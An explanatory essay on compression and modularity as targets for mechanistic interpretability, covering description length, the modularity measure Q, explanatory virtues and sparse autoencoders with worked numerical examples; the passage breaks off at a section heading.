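# Compression and modularity as targets for mechanistic interpretability

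## Neural networks, explanations, and what compression and modularity mean

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how trained neural networks compute their outputs. Training produces a very long list of numbers that the network uses to turn questions into answers. Nobody wrote these numbers by hand, and reading through them doesn't explain how the network works, so researchers try to work backwards from them to an account of the computation that a person can follow and check. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi define the field by the kind of explanation it produces. Roughly, the explanation has to be about the network itself, refer to things really present in it, trace causes step by step, and be falsifiable.

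That leaves researchers with many choices about what to look for. Many think a good explanation should be short (compression) and should divide into parts that a person can study one at a time (modularity). Both terms have exact meanings from outside the field, which require some vocabulary to explain.

### The parts of a network

A neural network passes numbers through a series of layers. Its basic unit, the neuron, multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds up the results and applies a simple function to the sum. A common choice is ReLU, which turns negative sums into zero and leaves other sums unchanged. A neuron with weights 2 and −1 that receives 3 and 4 produces 2; if it receives 1 and 4, the sum is −2 and it produces 0.

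The network's parameters are the weights and a few other numbers that training fixes, and they stay the same whatever the input. The units produce numbers called activations, which change with the input. In transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, "neuron" usually has a narrower meaning. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) uses it for the hidden units of the MLP layers, which alternate with attention layers that carry information from one word to another.

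Olah, in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, compares a neural network's parameters to a compiled program and its activations to the contents of memory while the program runs. Someone who reverse-engineers a compiled program has no variable names, so they have to work out which stretches of memory belong together and what each one represents before they can understand any of the instructions. Someone interpreting a neural network has to do the same with its activations.

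A feature corresponds to a variable. It is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "there is a car in this picture" or "this noun is plural". Olah admits that a satisfying definition is surprisingly hard to find. If any function of the input counts as a feature, then "car or cat" is as good a feature as "car", which seems wrong. One definition Olah offers instead is that features are the properties a network would ideally represent with a dedicated neuron if it had enough neurons.

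The activations of a layer with 500 neurons are 500 numbers, which together mark a point in a 500-dimensional space. Researchers often take a feature to be a direction in that space. When a feature has a neuron to itself, its direction runs along that neuron's axis. A circuit is a subset of the network's parts and connections that carries out a particular behavior. Researchers test a proposed circuit by ablation, which means removing or weakening a part and seeing what changes.

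It would be convenient if every feature had its own neuron, but only some do, such as curves, which individual neurons in image models detect. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several seemingly unrelated things. The most famous of these responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, as Cammarata recounts in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*.

The leading explanation has been the superposition hypothesis, which Cammarata now disputes. It holds that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. Elhage, Hume and colleagues showed that this can happen in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), where they trained a tiny network to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were usually active, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three.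 When they were rarely active, it began to store extra features at other angles.

Five directions spread evenly around a circle are 72 degrees apart, so switching on one feature also looks like switching on each of its two neighbors at about 31% strength. A ReLU with a slightly negative offset can filter out these false signals when only one feature is active, but they add up when several are active at once, so it matters that features are rarely active.

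Elhage and colleagues argue that features sometimes line up with neurons because of the function each neuron applies to its own sum. Without that function, one could rotate the space of activations, undo the rotation in the next layer's weights, and have a network that behaves identically but has different axes. The function makes the neuron axes special, and they call these axes a privileged basis. A privileged basis makes it reasonable to ask what a single neuron means, but it does not guarantee an answer. They also said it was unclear how far results from such small networks carry over to real ones.

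### Description length

The description length of an explanation is the number of bits needed to state it, plus the number needed to state whatever it leaves unexplained. The standard way to make this precise is the two-part code, which belongs to the minimum description length principle of Jorma Rissanen; Grünwald, in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, gives the full theory. Write $H$ for the hypothesis, or rule, and $D$ for the data. The total is

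$$L(H) + L(D \mid H),$$

where $L(H)$ is the length of the rule in bits and $L(D \mid H)$ is the length of the data for someone who already has the rule. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) sets this up as a message. Alice and Bob have the same list of inputs and have agreed on a code, and Alice has to send Bob the outputs in as few bits as possible.

One example is addition modulo 113, which means adding two numbers between 0 and 112 and subtracting 113 if the sum is 113 or more. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 pairs. Bob already has the pairs, so Alice only needs to send the answers. Each answer is one of 113 possibilities, so it takes $\log_2 113$, or about 6.8 bits, and the whole table takes roughly 87,000 bits.

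Alice can instead send a rule. The line of code `def f(a, b): return (a + b) % 113` has 33 characters, or 264 bits at eight bits per character.

Now suppose the table comes from a network that gets 128 entries wrong, about one in a hundred. The rule no longer reproduces the data, so Alice has to send corrections. Each correction consists of three numbers between 0 and 112 (the pair and the network's actual answer), so it takes about 20.5 bits, three times as many as a table entry. The 128 corrections add about 2,600 bits. A code that ignored the order of the corrections would save about 700 bits, but the simple one will do here.

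| What Alice sends | Rule (bits) | Everything else (bits) | Total (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The full table | 0 | 87,087 | 87,087 |
| The rule, if it never fails | 264 | 0 | 264 |
| The rule and 128 corrections | 264 | 2,619 | 2,883 |
| The rule without "% 113", and corrections to a table with no errors | 216 | 129,474 | 129,690 |

The rule in the last row is too simple. Leaving out the wraparound shortens it by 48 bits, but it then fails on 6,328 pairs, and correcting them takes more bits than sending the table. In general, an addition to the rule shortens the total description if it takes fewer than 20.5 bits for each correction it makes unnecessary. For example, if 112 of the 128 errors lie in one row because the network answers 0 whenever the first number is 7, the clause `if a == 7: return 0` takes 152 bits and replaces about 2,290 bits of corrections. If the errors are scattered at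 random, no such clause exists, and listing them takes the fewest bits.

Both terms are necessary. Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2024), in *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning*, note that minimizing only the first gives a rule so general that it fits the data badly, while minimizing only the second gives a rule that overfits accidental features of the data. *Kolmogorov Last Discovery* (2023) adds that one can always reach the smallest total with a rule that permits only the exact data. In the example, Alice could write all 128 corrections into the code as special cases. The total would hardly change, but the rule would be useless to a reader. The goal is therefore a description that is close to the shortest and whose first part is simple.

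These ideas build on Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that generates the data. A two-part description amounts to a program that generates the data, so it cannot be shorter than the Kolmogorov complexity by more than a fixed constant. No algorithm can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general, so practical work uses a more restricted language, and the length of a description then depends on the language chosen.

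The same accounting works when the rule is a network, if we choose how to write each weight in bits. Lan and colleagues write each weight as a fraction, so that 2/5 takes 13 bits. Under this scheme, a smaller weight can have a longer code. For example, 0.02234 is 1117/50,000, which takes more bits than 0.1, or 1/10.

*A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks* (Abudy, Well et al., 2025) used this code to select small networks that predict the next symbol in strings such as "aaabbb", which have equal numbers of a's and b's. The network with the lowest total took 139 bits to encode, and the training data took another 1,529. Selecting for fit alone, under a generous cap on size, gave a network that took 430 bits, with 1,488 for the data. The second network was 291 bits longer and saved only 41 bits on the data. On a test set, its prediction error was 13% above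 the theoretical optimum, compared with 0.1% for the shorter network.

Addition modulo 113 is also a real test case. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the possible input pairs. It soon got every training pair right but did badly on the others, as one would expect if it had memorized the training pairs. After around 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly 100%. The reported layer sizes imply roughly 226,000 parameters, or about seven million bits at 32 bits each. That is about eighty times the length of the table the network computes, which leaves plenty of room for a shorter description.

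The description they found is not the one-line program above. The network turns each number into a rotation, represented by $\cos(w_k a)$ and $\sin(w_k a)$ with $w_k = 2\pi k/113$, and does so for five values of $k$: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. It then combines the two rotations with the schoolbook identity

$$\cos(x+y) = \cos x \cos y - \sin x \sin y,$$

where $x$ is $w_k a$ and $y$ is $w_k b$, and with the matching identity for the sine. For every possible answer $c$ it computes $\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$, which is largest when $c$ is the right answer. The five waves reinforce each other there and tend to cancel elsewhere. Ablation supports this account: removing the five frequencies reduced the network to guessing, and removing the other 95% of frequencies slightly improved it.

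So `(a + b) % 113` predicts the trained network's answers almost perfectly but doesn't describe how the network computes them. It lacks mechanistic faithfulness, which is the degree to which an explanation matches the network's computation and not only its outputs. This matters in practice even for a task this small. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers* (2024) summarizes later work, which found that other networks learn modular addition by a different algorithm, and that one network can run several algorithms in parallel.

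### Near-decomposability and the measure Q

A module is a part of a network that interacts strongly within itself and weakly with the rest, so a person can study it largely on its own. The idea goes back to *The Architecture of Complexity* (Simon, 1962), which calls systems with such parts nearly decomposable. Simon's example is a building with perfectly insulated outer walls. Good but imperfect insulation separates the rooms, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. At first every cubicle has a different temperature. A few hours later the temperature within each room has evened out, but the rooms still differ. After several days the whole building is at almost the same temperature.

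Simon drew two propositions from this. In the short run, each part behaves approximately independently of the others. In the long run, each part depends on the others only in an aggregate way. For example, once the temperature within a room has evened out, one thermometer reading is enough to describe it, and the individual cubicles no longer matter to the rest of the building.

Modularity can shorten the description of a system. A hundred cubicles have 4,950 pairs that might exchange heat. If the cubicles are grouped into ten rooms of ten, a good approximation needs only the 450 pairs inside rooms and the 45 pairs of rooms, a tenth of the original number. Repetition also helps. Simon shortens the description of a 64-letter array to 35 symbols by naming its few recurring blocks. But he also saw a difficulty for anyone looking for modules. Complex systems without this structure may exist and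 largely escape notice because people cannot understand them.

Near-decomposability is a matter of degree, and for networks of nodes and links the most familiar way to put a number on it is the modularity measure $Q$, which Mark Newman and Michelle Girvan introduced. Someone proposes a division of the nodes into groups, and $Q$ scores the division:

$$Q = \sum_c \left( \frac{L_c}{m} - \left( \frac{d_c}{2m} \right)^2 \right).$$

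Here $m$ is the number of links in the whole network, $L_c$ is the number of links inside group $c$, and $d_c$ is the sum of the degrees of the group's nodes, where a node's degree is the number of links touching it. The first term is the share of all links that fall inside the group. The second is the share expected by chance, and *Quality functions in community detection* (2007) explains why. If we cut every link in half and rejoin the $2m$ loose ends at random, a given end belongs to group $c$ with probability $d_c/2m$, so both ends of a link belong to it with probability $(d_c/2m)^2$.

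Two triangles joined by a single link are a simple example. The network has seven links, so $m = 7$. Each triangle has three internal links, and its degrees add up to 7 (two for each internal link, one for the bridge). Each triangle contributes 3/7 − (7/14)² ≈ 0.18 to $Q$, for a total of about 0.36. Moving the node at one end of the bridge into the other triangle's group lowers $Q$ to about 0.12, and putting all six nodes in one group gives 0.

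Fortunato and Barthélemy, in *Resolution limit in community detection*, say that a $Q$ above 0.3 or 0.4 usually indicates real modules, but random networks can also reach high values, so the number means little without comparing it with theirs. More seriously, they found that $Q$ has a built-in scale that depends on the size of the whole network, and it can miss modules below that scale however distinct they are. In a ring of 30 fully connected five-node clusters, with single links between neighboring clusters, the obvious division into 30 clusters scores 0.876, but merging neighboring clusters into pairs scores 0.888. *Geometry and Geography of Complex Networks* (2025) still counts $Q$ among the most widely used measures and advises caution. An adjustable version can detect smaller groups but may split large ones artificially.

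Applying $Q$ to a neural network also requires deciding what the nodes and links are. Neurons and weights are the obvious candidates, but if features do not correspond to neurons, dividing the neurons into groups may not separate anything meaningful. Olah argues that a program written as one giant function is hard to understand, but a program whose memory does not break down into meaningful variables is far worse. On this view, understanding a network requires finding its features, and modularity makes the network easier to understand once they are known.

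### What a target is

A target is a property that researchers decide an explanation should have and then use as a criterion. If the score changes smoothly as the explanation changes, they can optimize it directly by gradient descent, the method of small repeated adjustments used to train networks. The bit length of a network does not change smoothly, so Abudy and colleagues instead searched with a genetic algorithm, which mutates candidate networks and keeps the better ones. A common procedure for finding a high $Q$ is also a search, moving one node at a time into whichever neighboring group raises the score most. Researchers can also use a criterion only to compare finished explanations. For example, they can count the bits in two explanations under an agreed code, even though the shortest possible description of a network cannot be computed in general.

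In *a framing for interpretability* (2023), Nina Panickssery, writing as Nina, proposed that researchers look for a version of a network's computation that is both more compressed and more modular. Compression here means choosing a signal one cares about and discarding the rest as noise. For the network with 128 wrong answers, that choice depends on what the researcher wants to know. Someone who only wants to know what function the network has learned, not how it computes the answers, can drop the errors and keep the 264-bit rule, but the other 2,619 bits are needed to know when it will fail.

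## The case for starting from a picture of a good explanation

In a 2023 post that she called handwavy, Nina Panickssery argued for deciding which kinds of description are worth having before opening up a trained network, rather than describing whatever turns up and deciding afterwards. She claimed that researchers can rewrite a network as a more compressed and more modular computational graph, which is a diagram of steps in which each step uses the results of earlier ones. She thought adopting this framing could change what the field works on.

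### What a rewrite would buy

In her view, the point of interpreting a network is to get stronger guarantees about its behavior than black-box testing can give by trying many inputs and looking at the outputs. Such testing misses bad behavior when the input that triggers it is hard to find or unlike anything in the test set.

Suppose the network that adds modulo 113 answers 0 whenever the first number is 7 and is right everywhere else. It is then wrong on 112 of the 12,769 possible pairs. A tester who tries 100 random pairs has about a 41% chance of seeing nothing wrong, while someone reading the same function written as a program would immediately find the fault in the line `if a == 7: return 0`. The tester could try every pair for this network, but not every input for a language model, since a vocabulary of 50,000 words allows about $10^{94}$ inputs of 20 words.

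Modularity further reduces the work of checking. A function of 40 yes-or-no inputs has about 1.1 trillion cases. If it splits into four modules that each turn ten of the inputs into one yes or no, and a last step that combines the four answers, checking every part takes 4 × 1,024 + 16 = 4,112 cases.

But all of these checks test the rewrite, and their results apply to the network only if the rewrite is faithful. If a researcher drops the 112 errors as noise, the remaining program passes every test, but the network still gets those pairs wrong. So the rewrite saves work only if someone can also show, with reasonable effort, that it matches the network.

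Panickssery gives several reasons to expect good rewrites to exist. Human concepts already compress the data that networks learn from. The architecture restricts which functions a network can learn. The world is modular, and training by small local improvements should find modular algorithms more easily, because a network can learn their pieces independently or add them one at a time. She accepts that interpretation could be cryptographically hard in the worst case, but doubts that ordinary training produces such networks. None of these arguments rests on measurements, and one commenter under the post drew the opposite conclusion from superposition, arguing that the network is already the compressed version because it has to fit so much of a complicated world into its parameters.

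### The proposal, step by step

In a transformer, each word position has a list of numbers called the residual stream, and every layer adds to its values. Panickssery treats this list as a shared state and the parts of the network as channels that read from it and write to it. The proposal begins by dividing the network into blocks, most naturally along the lines of the architecture, with each MLP layer and each attention head (one of the parallel units inside an attention layer) as a separate block.

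A block probably uses only a little of the shared state, and the next step is to find out which part. Take an MLP block. If $x$ is the state and $f(x)$ is what the block adds to it, then near a typical state $x_0$

$$f(x) \approx f(x_0) + J\,(x - x_0),$$

where $J$ is a table of gradients. Each entry of $J$ gives the change in one output number per unit change in one input number. This is the linearized block. The standard way to simplify such a table is the singular value decomposition, which writes it as a sum of simple pieces and keeps the $r$ largest:

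$$J \approx \sum_{i=1}^{r} \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^{\top}.$$

Each $v_i$ is a direction the block reads, $u_i$ is the direction it writes in response, and $\sigma_i$ is the strength of the connection. If the state has 768 numbers, $J$ has 589,824 entries, but ten pieces take 15,370 numbers.

For example, suppose the state has three numbers and the block is a single ReLU neuron that reads the first two, with weights 2 and −1, and adds its output to the third. When the first two numbers are 3 and 4, the neuron is on. One piece then describes the whole block, reading the direction (2, −1, 0) and writing the direction (0, 0, 1). When they are 1 and 4, the neuron is off and every entry of $J$ is zero, so a linearization made around one input can be badly wrong around another. Panickssery addresses this by picking the directions that explain as much as possible of the block's output over the data the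 network processes, though a single linear map can still miss the effect of a neuron turning on and off.

Once every block has its short list of directions, a researcher can compare what one block writes with what later blocks read. A later block that reads (0, 0, 1) depends on our neuron, while one that reads only (1, 0, 0) doesn't depend on it directly. These matches form the graph. Running different kinds of data through it reveals circuits by showing which channels each kind of input uses.

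In 2023, many researchers instead took the activations at one point in the network and looked for the best encoding under an assumption that seemed suitable, such as sparseness. Panickssery objected that those activations were not optimized to inform a human reader. Other parts of the network use them, so a good encoding should depend on what information those parts use. She proposed the scheme without reporting any experiments.

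### Which signals matter

Discarding noise requires some idea of what matters, and Panickssery wrote that "we have a good idea of what signals we care about." A commenter found this dubious and asked for evidence or at least a clarification. The commenter wrote that the claim, read narrowly, is an irrelevant tautology, and that the real question is which signals are important, and we may not know the answer.

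I think this is easy to underrate, because toy examples hide it.

It is easy to say what counts as signal in modular addition, but harder in a language model that might be deceiving its users, where researchers may discard the signal that matters because they didn't think to keep it.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi largely accept the point. They argue that the best explanation depends on what the reader wants to do with it, and that someone who wants a guarantee needs more precision than someone who wants a crude intervention. They cite the researcher Dmitry Vaintrob's maxim that one can only interpret a network at a given scale of precision, and add that one also has to choose how to measure precision. This saves the framing but makes the target depend on a purpose that somebody has to state first. Some researchers go further and choose their research directly by its practical use.

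### Every method already has a target

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) divides the reverse engineering of a network into three stages: decomposing the network into parts, describing what each part does, and validating the descriptions. The work on modular addition by Nanda and colleagues fits this scheme well. They separated five frequencies, described each one as a rotation, and removed frequencies to see whether the network failed as predicted.

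A bad decomposition spoils the two later stages. For example, the neuron that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars can be correctly described as "cat faces or car fronts". That description would pass a test of when the neuron is active, but it explains little about how the network recognizes a car. A network can be divided in endlessly many ways, so researchers need a criterion for choosing a decomposition before they have any descriptions to compare.

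Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that interpretability cannot rely on data alone. Their example is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. Researchers don't tell it which features to find, but by using it they assume that features are directions and that only a few are active at once. Some popular designs also assume that a feature is rarely both important and weakly active. Earlier work they cite on separating the factors behind a dataset showed that the task has no general solution without assumptions of this kind.

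So researchers either state their target or use one that came with their tools. This is a good argument for stating the target, but choosing compression or modularity over other targets needs a separate argument.

### Understanding and compression

This argument for compression comes mostly from philosophy. *Understanding as Compression* (Wilkenfeld, 2019) proposes that one person understands a thing better than another to the extent that they can generate more useful information about it from a shorter accurate description. On this view, a person who understands something has a small core of information and a process for unpacking it.

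Wilkenfeld's example is a fellow graduate student who memorized an entire proof in logic so that he could write quickly in an exam. If he had forgotten even a trivial step, he would have been lost. A seasoned logician remembers the outline and the rules, and rebuilds the rest. Wilkenfeld rejects the objection that only usefulness matters here, not compression. He argues that understanding has to extend to new cases, and that someone who gets many new results out of a theory understands it better than someone who gets only one. If so, compression matters too, because understanding depends on how much a person can produce from the information they have stored.

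He concedes that not every compression helps. A rule for a run of similar symbols would shorten a proof without helping anyone understand it. He replies that people rarely compress like that. This is a good reply for human memory, but not for a computer searching for the shortest description of a network, because the search can easily find unhelpful compressions.

Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *Why We Care About Understanding*, take this problem more seriously. Kepler compressed Tycho Brahe's records of the planets into three laws. A stenographer could also have compressed them by writing them in shorthand, but would have learned nothing about planets, because shorthand exploits patterns in the notation rather than in the planets' motions. Queloz and Beckmann conclude that understanding a domain means having a model of how its parts are connected, and that compression is only the "shadow"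 of understanding. On this view, a short description is a sign of understanding, but it can mislead.

They also explain why people want explanations so much shorter than prediction alone requires. People have to show others that they understand, and to teach what they know, and both are easier with a few principles. A system trained only for prediction doesn't have to do either. This partly answers the commenter who said that the network is already the compressed version. The network may have compressed its data very well for prediction and still be useless for explaining anything to another person.

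This support seems somewhat limited, because Wilkenfeld works mainly from his own intuitions about cases, as he says himself, and his subject is the state of a person's mind. A written account of a network is only half of his pair. The reader supplies the other half, the process that unpacks it, so an explanation that is short for someone who knows trigonometry may be very long for someone who doesn't.

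### A longer list of virtues

A good explanation also needs more than a short description. The four conditions by which Ayonrinde and Jaburi define a mechanistic explanation exclude accounts of the larger system of prompts and tools around the network, explanations that rely on things that don't exist, such as an aether pushing a pen off a desk, and correlations without a causal link, such as predicting ice cream sales from shark attacks. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also want the explanation to match the network's activations at each layer, which is a way to measure mechanistic faithfulness.

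A complete printout of every calculation the network performs on an input always meets these conditions. It is perfectly faithful, but nobody learns anything from it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, use this case to separate valid explanations from good ones. They were also worried that Bilal Chughtai's team and Dashiell Stander's team, studying the same algorithmic task, had produced apparently valid explanations of the same model with contradictory mechanisms. To choose between rival explanations, Ayonrinde and Jaburi collect virtues from four traditions in the philosophy of science.

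| Virtue | An explanation has it if | Tradition |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | it makes the observed data probable | Bayesian, Kuhnian |
| Precision | it rules out much of what might have happened | Bayesian |
| Prior plausibility | background knowledge supports it | Bayesian |
| Co-explanation | it ties observations together, beyond predicting each one alone | Bayesian |
| Consistency | it contains no contradiction | Kuhnian |
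| Simplicity | it is short, or involves few things | Kuhnian |
| Fruitfulness | it predicts data that its inventor did not have | Kuhnian |
| Falsifiability | some possible observation would refute it | Deutschian |
| Being hard to vary | no small edit improves it | Deutschian |
| Lawfulness | it appeals to general laws | Nomological |

Most of these have formulas. To see how co-explanation is calculated, suppose an explanation predicts that two neurons always fire together, on half of all inputs. Predicting the neurons separately and multiplying the probabilities gives a 1/4 chance that both fire, while predicting them jointly gives 1/2. The ratio is 2, so the explanation's co-explanation is $\log_2 2 = 1$ bit.

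Simplicity, being hard to vary and fruitfulness matter most, in their view. An explanation $E$ of data $x$ is hard to vary if it is at a local maximum of

$$\log P(x \mid E) - k(E),$$

where $k$ measures complexity. If we measure both terms in bits, this is just the two-part description length with its sign reversed. Being hard to vary then means that no small edit shortens the total. Deleting "% 113" from the addition program, for example, makes the total far longer.

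Two of the three leading virtues are therefore closely related to compression, so the framework can't count as independent evidence for compression. The scoring rubric also favors it, giving full marks for simplicity only to methods that measure description length or the length of the shortest program, and partial credit to methods that count parts. Fruitfulness is distinct from compression, because a short explanation can still fail on new data.

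Ayonrinde and Jaburi used the rubric to rate clustering, sparse autoencoders, circuits, and compact proofs. Compact proofs turn an explanation into a formal guarantee of performance, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider them promising because they take many of the virtues into account. None of the four methods got the top rating for lawfulness. The ratings are two people's judgments, but others can repeat the exercise with the published rubric.

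The table doesn't include modularity. The closest idea is local decodability, which an appendix suggests as a further virtue. It means that a reader should be able to retrieve one piece of an explanation without going through the whole.

### When shorter means more tangled

Compression and modularity often go together. Dividing Simon's building into rooms cut the number of interactions to a tenth. But they can also pull apart, as programmers know well. Panickssery points to minified JavaScript, code that a tool has shortened for faster loading and that people find very hard to read. The same thing happens with this Python function, which tests for leap years:

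`def is_leap(year): return year % 4 == 0 and (year % 100 != 0 or year % 400 == 0)`

It has 80 characters. The following version gives the same answers in 31:

`f=lambda y:y%(400,4)[y%100>0]<1`

The long version states the calendar's rules one after another, and a reader can check each one. The short version uses the result of a comparison to pick a number from a list and then divides by that number. No clause in it corresponds to the rule about centuries.

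Sometimes a full count of the bits removes the conflict. Queloz and Beckmann discuss a system of logic that replaces "and", "or", "not" and the rest with a single symbol meaning "not both". This shortens the vocabulary, but "A if and only if B" now takes eleven copies of the symbol. When the count includes the formulas that people will actually write, the total is longer than before. A full count doesn't remove the conflict in the leap-year example, because both functions are always right, so there are no corrections to add, and the tangled one is still shorter.

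Shared parts cause a different problem, because they can make a program shorter but less modular. Consider a program with two independent groups of three procedures, where every procedure is linked to the other two in its group. As a network, this is two separate triangles, with a modularity $Q$ of 0.5. If one procedure in the first group is identical to one in the second, both groups can use a single copy. This shortens the program from six procedures to five, but the best possible $Q$ falls to 0.11. Editing or ablating the shared procedure now changes both behaviors.

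Real networks share parts across tasks too. Induction heads are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy what came after it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi note evidence that models reuse them for many tasks. They count this in favor of an explanation because one part then accounts for many observations, but it is an obstacle for someone who wants to study each task separately.

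Ayonrinde and Jaburi make the trade-off more exact with their idea of local decodability. They describe an inverse relation between the length of an explanation and the number of places one must consult to recover one bit of it, and say that its exact limit is unknown. Similarly, if a weather station stores each hour's temperature as a change from the hour before, the record is shorter because the changes are small numbers, but finding the temperature on the last day of the year means adding up thousands of them.

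A researcher who wants both compression and modularity therefore has to decide how many extra bits a separate part is worth. Panickssery doesn't say how many. Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026) have since proposed a mathematical framework, in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, that builds on both description length and compositionality, the principle that the parts of a thing and the way they combine determine the whole. The right number of bits probably depends on the task. An explanation that repeats the shared procedure in each place helps a researcher change one behavior without changing the others, but an explanation that states the procedure once is better for finding everything that would break if the procedure failed.

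## Short descriptions of a network's activations

Most researchers who look for a short description of a language model start with its activations. They usually use a sparse autoencoder and hope that each entry in its dictionary represents a single feature.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

Let $x$ be the activations at one point in the network. In the small version of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, $x$ might be the 768 numbers of the residual stream. The autoencoder has two halves. The encoder turns $x$ into a longer list $z$ with one number per dictionary entry, most of them zero. The decoder multiplies each entry by its number and adds up the results to get a reconstruction $\hat{x}$:

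$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_E\,x + b_E), \qquad \hat{x} = W_D\,z + b_D.$$

The columns of $W_D$ are the dictionary entries. Training adjusts all of these weights to minimize

$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i.$$

The first term is the reconstruction error and the second is a sparsity penalty. Researchers want to limit the number of active entries, called $L_0$, but this count changes in discrete steps, so gradient descent can't minimize it directly. They use the sum of the $z_i$ as a smoother substitute, and $\lambda$ sets the tradeoff between reconstruction error and sparsity.

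Suppose $x$ is (3, 4) and the dictionary contains (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). One exact code uses the first two entries at strengths 3 and 4, with a penalty of $7\lambda$. Another uses only the third entry at strength 5, with a penalty of $5\lambda$, so training favors it. The penalty also makes strengths too small, an effect called shrinkage. With $\lambda = 1$, the loss is lowest when the third entry has strength 4.5 instead of 5. *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (Karvonen, 2025) describes a common alternative, the TopK autoencoder, which has no such penalty and keeps only the $K$ largest activations.

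*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) traces this idea to neuroscience and signal processing, where researchers in the 1990s broke natural images into sparse sums and found that the pieces resembled what cells in the visual cortex respond to. The older methods usually searched for the best code for each input separately. That is too slow for a language model, so a sparse autoencoder uses a trained encoder to produce the code in one step.

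### The autoencoder as a message

*Interpretability as Compression* (Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey, 2024) treats the autoencoder as a way of sending activations to someone else, much like Alice's message to Bob in the addition example. Alice sends the decoder once and then a code $z$ for each list of activations, and Bob runs the decoder on each code to get $\hat{x}$. The description length is the bits for the codes plus the bits for the decoder.

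This message is lossy because Alice never sends the corrections $x - \hat{x}$. The researcher fixes a tolerance in advance and looks for the shortest message that stays within it. The tolerance can limit the reconstruction error, or how much worse the language model's predictions get when $\hat{x}$ replaces $x$.

Ayonrinde and colleagues wanted a better criterion than sparsity, because sparsity alone favors ever wider dictionaries. In the example above, adding the entry (0.6, 0.8) cut the number of active entries from two to one. If we keep adding entries like this until every activation in the dataset has its own, $L_0$ is 1 and the error is zero, but the dictionary is a copy of the data.

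Counting bits puts a price on width. With $D$ entries in the dictionary, it takes $\log_2 D$ bits to name an active one and $B$ more to give its strength, so

$$\text{bits per activation vector} \lesssim L_0\,(B + \log_2 D).$$

*Interpretability as Compression* calculates that describing activations with an existing GPT-2 autoencoder takes 1,405 bits per token (a word or piece of a word), with 65 of 25,000 entries active and 7 bits for each strength. Sending the 768 raw activations at the same precision takes 5,376. For the sparse extreme, the paper considers a dictionary with one entry for every possible text of 128 tokens and reports 13,993 bits. A commenter on the forum version couldn't reproduce that number, which came from multiplying the 1,999 bits of the index by 7. The paper's own formula adds the 7, which gives 2,006. The autoencoder's description is still the shortest, but it is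 the only one of the three that loses information.

The comparison depends on counting every possible text, but a real dataset contains far fewer. For a dataset of a billion tokens, a dictionary with one entry per token needs only 30 bits to identify an entry, or 37 including the strength, far below 1,405. The length of the codes therefore doesn't rule out memorization by itself. To rule it out, either the description length has to include the dictionary, or the tolerance has to apply to new data, where a memorized dictionary does badly.

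Ayonrinde and colleagues leave out the dictionary when they compare autoencoders, because Alice sends it only once and its share of the total description length shrinks as the dataset grows. Leaving it out is reasonable if the dictionary's size is fixed.

An autoencoder with 20 active entries out of 16,384 needs 14 bits for each active entry's index and 8 for its value, or 440 bits in total. One with 15 active entries out of 1,048,576 needs 20 bits for each index and 8 for each value, or 420 bits in total. The second is sparser and uses fewer bits per activation, but its dictionary is much larger. If each dictionary entry consists of 768 numbers at 8 bits each, the first dictionary takes about 0.1 billion bits and the second 6.4 billion.

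| Activation vectors sent | 16,384 entries, 20 active (billion bits) | 1,048,576 entries, 15 active (billion bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 44.1 | 48.4 |
| 250 million | 110.1 | 111.4 |
| 5 billion | 2,200.1 | 2,106.4 |

The wider dictionary makes the total description shorter once there are more than about 317 million vectors to describe. Karvonen gives 250 million to 5 billion tokens as the typical amount of training data for an autoencoder, so this threshold is within that range.

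The description length also depends on the choice of code. The order of the active entries carries no information, and a code that ignores it needs about 379 bits for the first autoencoder and 380 for the second. With this code, the wider dictionary loses its advantage even without counting the bits needed to describe the dictionary itself.

One can also reduce the storage that the dictionary itself needs. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) fixes in advance which few positions in each entry may be nonzero, and plots storage against fidelity for a small language model whose activations have 512 numbers. With 32 positions per entry, for example, the dictionary would have a sixteenth as many numbers to learn.

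### Independent additivity

A short code could still be unreadable. A powerful nonlinear decoder might compress the activations further, but the meaning of each number in the code would then depend on all the others. Ayonrinde and colleagues therefore add a second requirement, which they call independent additivity. If $e(z)$ is the explanation of a code and $z_i$ is the part of the code that belongs to entry $i$, then

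$$e(z) \approx \sum_i e(z_i).$$

Modularity here requires that someone who understands each active dictionary entry separately also understands them together. For example, someone who understands "big", "blue", "bouncy" and "ball" also understands "the big blue bouncy ball". Without this property, a reader of a dictionary with 25,000 entries might have to study about 312 million pairs, and then the larger groups. Requiring modularity as well as compression rules out some of the shortest codes.

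A linear decoder meets the requirement because it adds the entries without letting them interact. Some decoders with a tree structure, where one entry can be active only if its parent is, also meet it. But a reader may not be able to interpret entries separately even when their vectors add independently. Ayonrinde and colleagues count the raw activations as independently additive in their GPT-2 comparison, and elsewhere describe those same activations as too entangled to interpret. The neuron that responds to cat faces and car fronts also makes a separate contribution to the sum, but a reader has to look at other neurons to know which of the two it represents.

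### The experiment on handwritten digits

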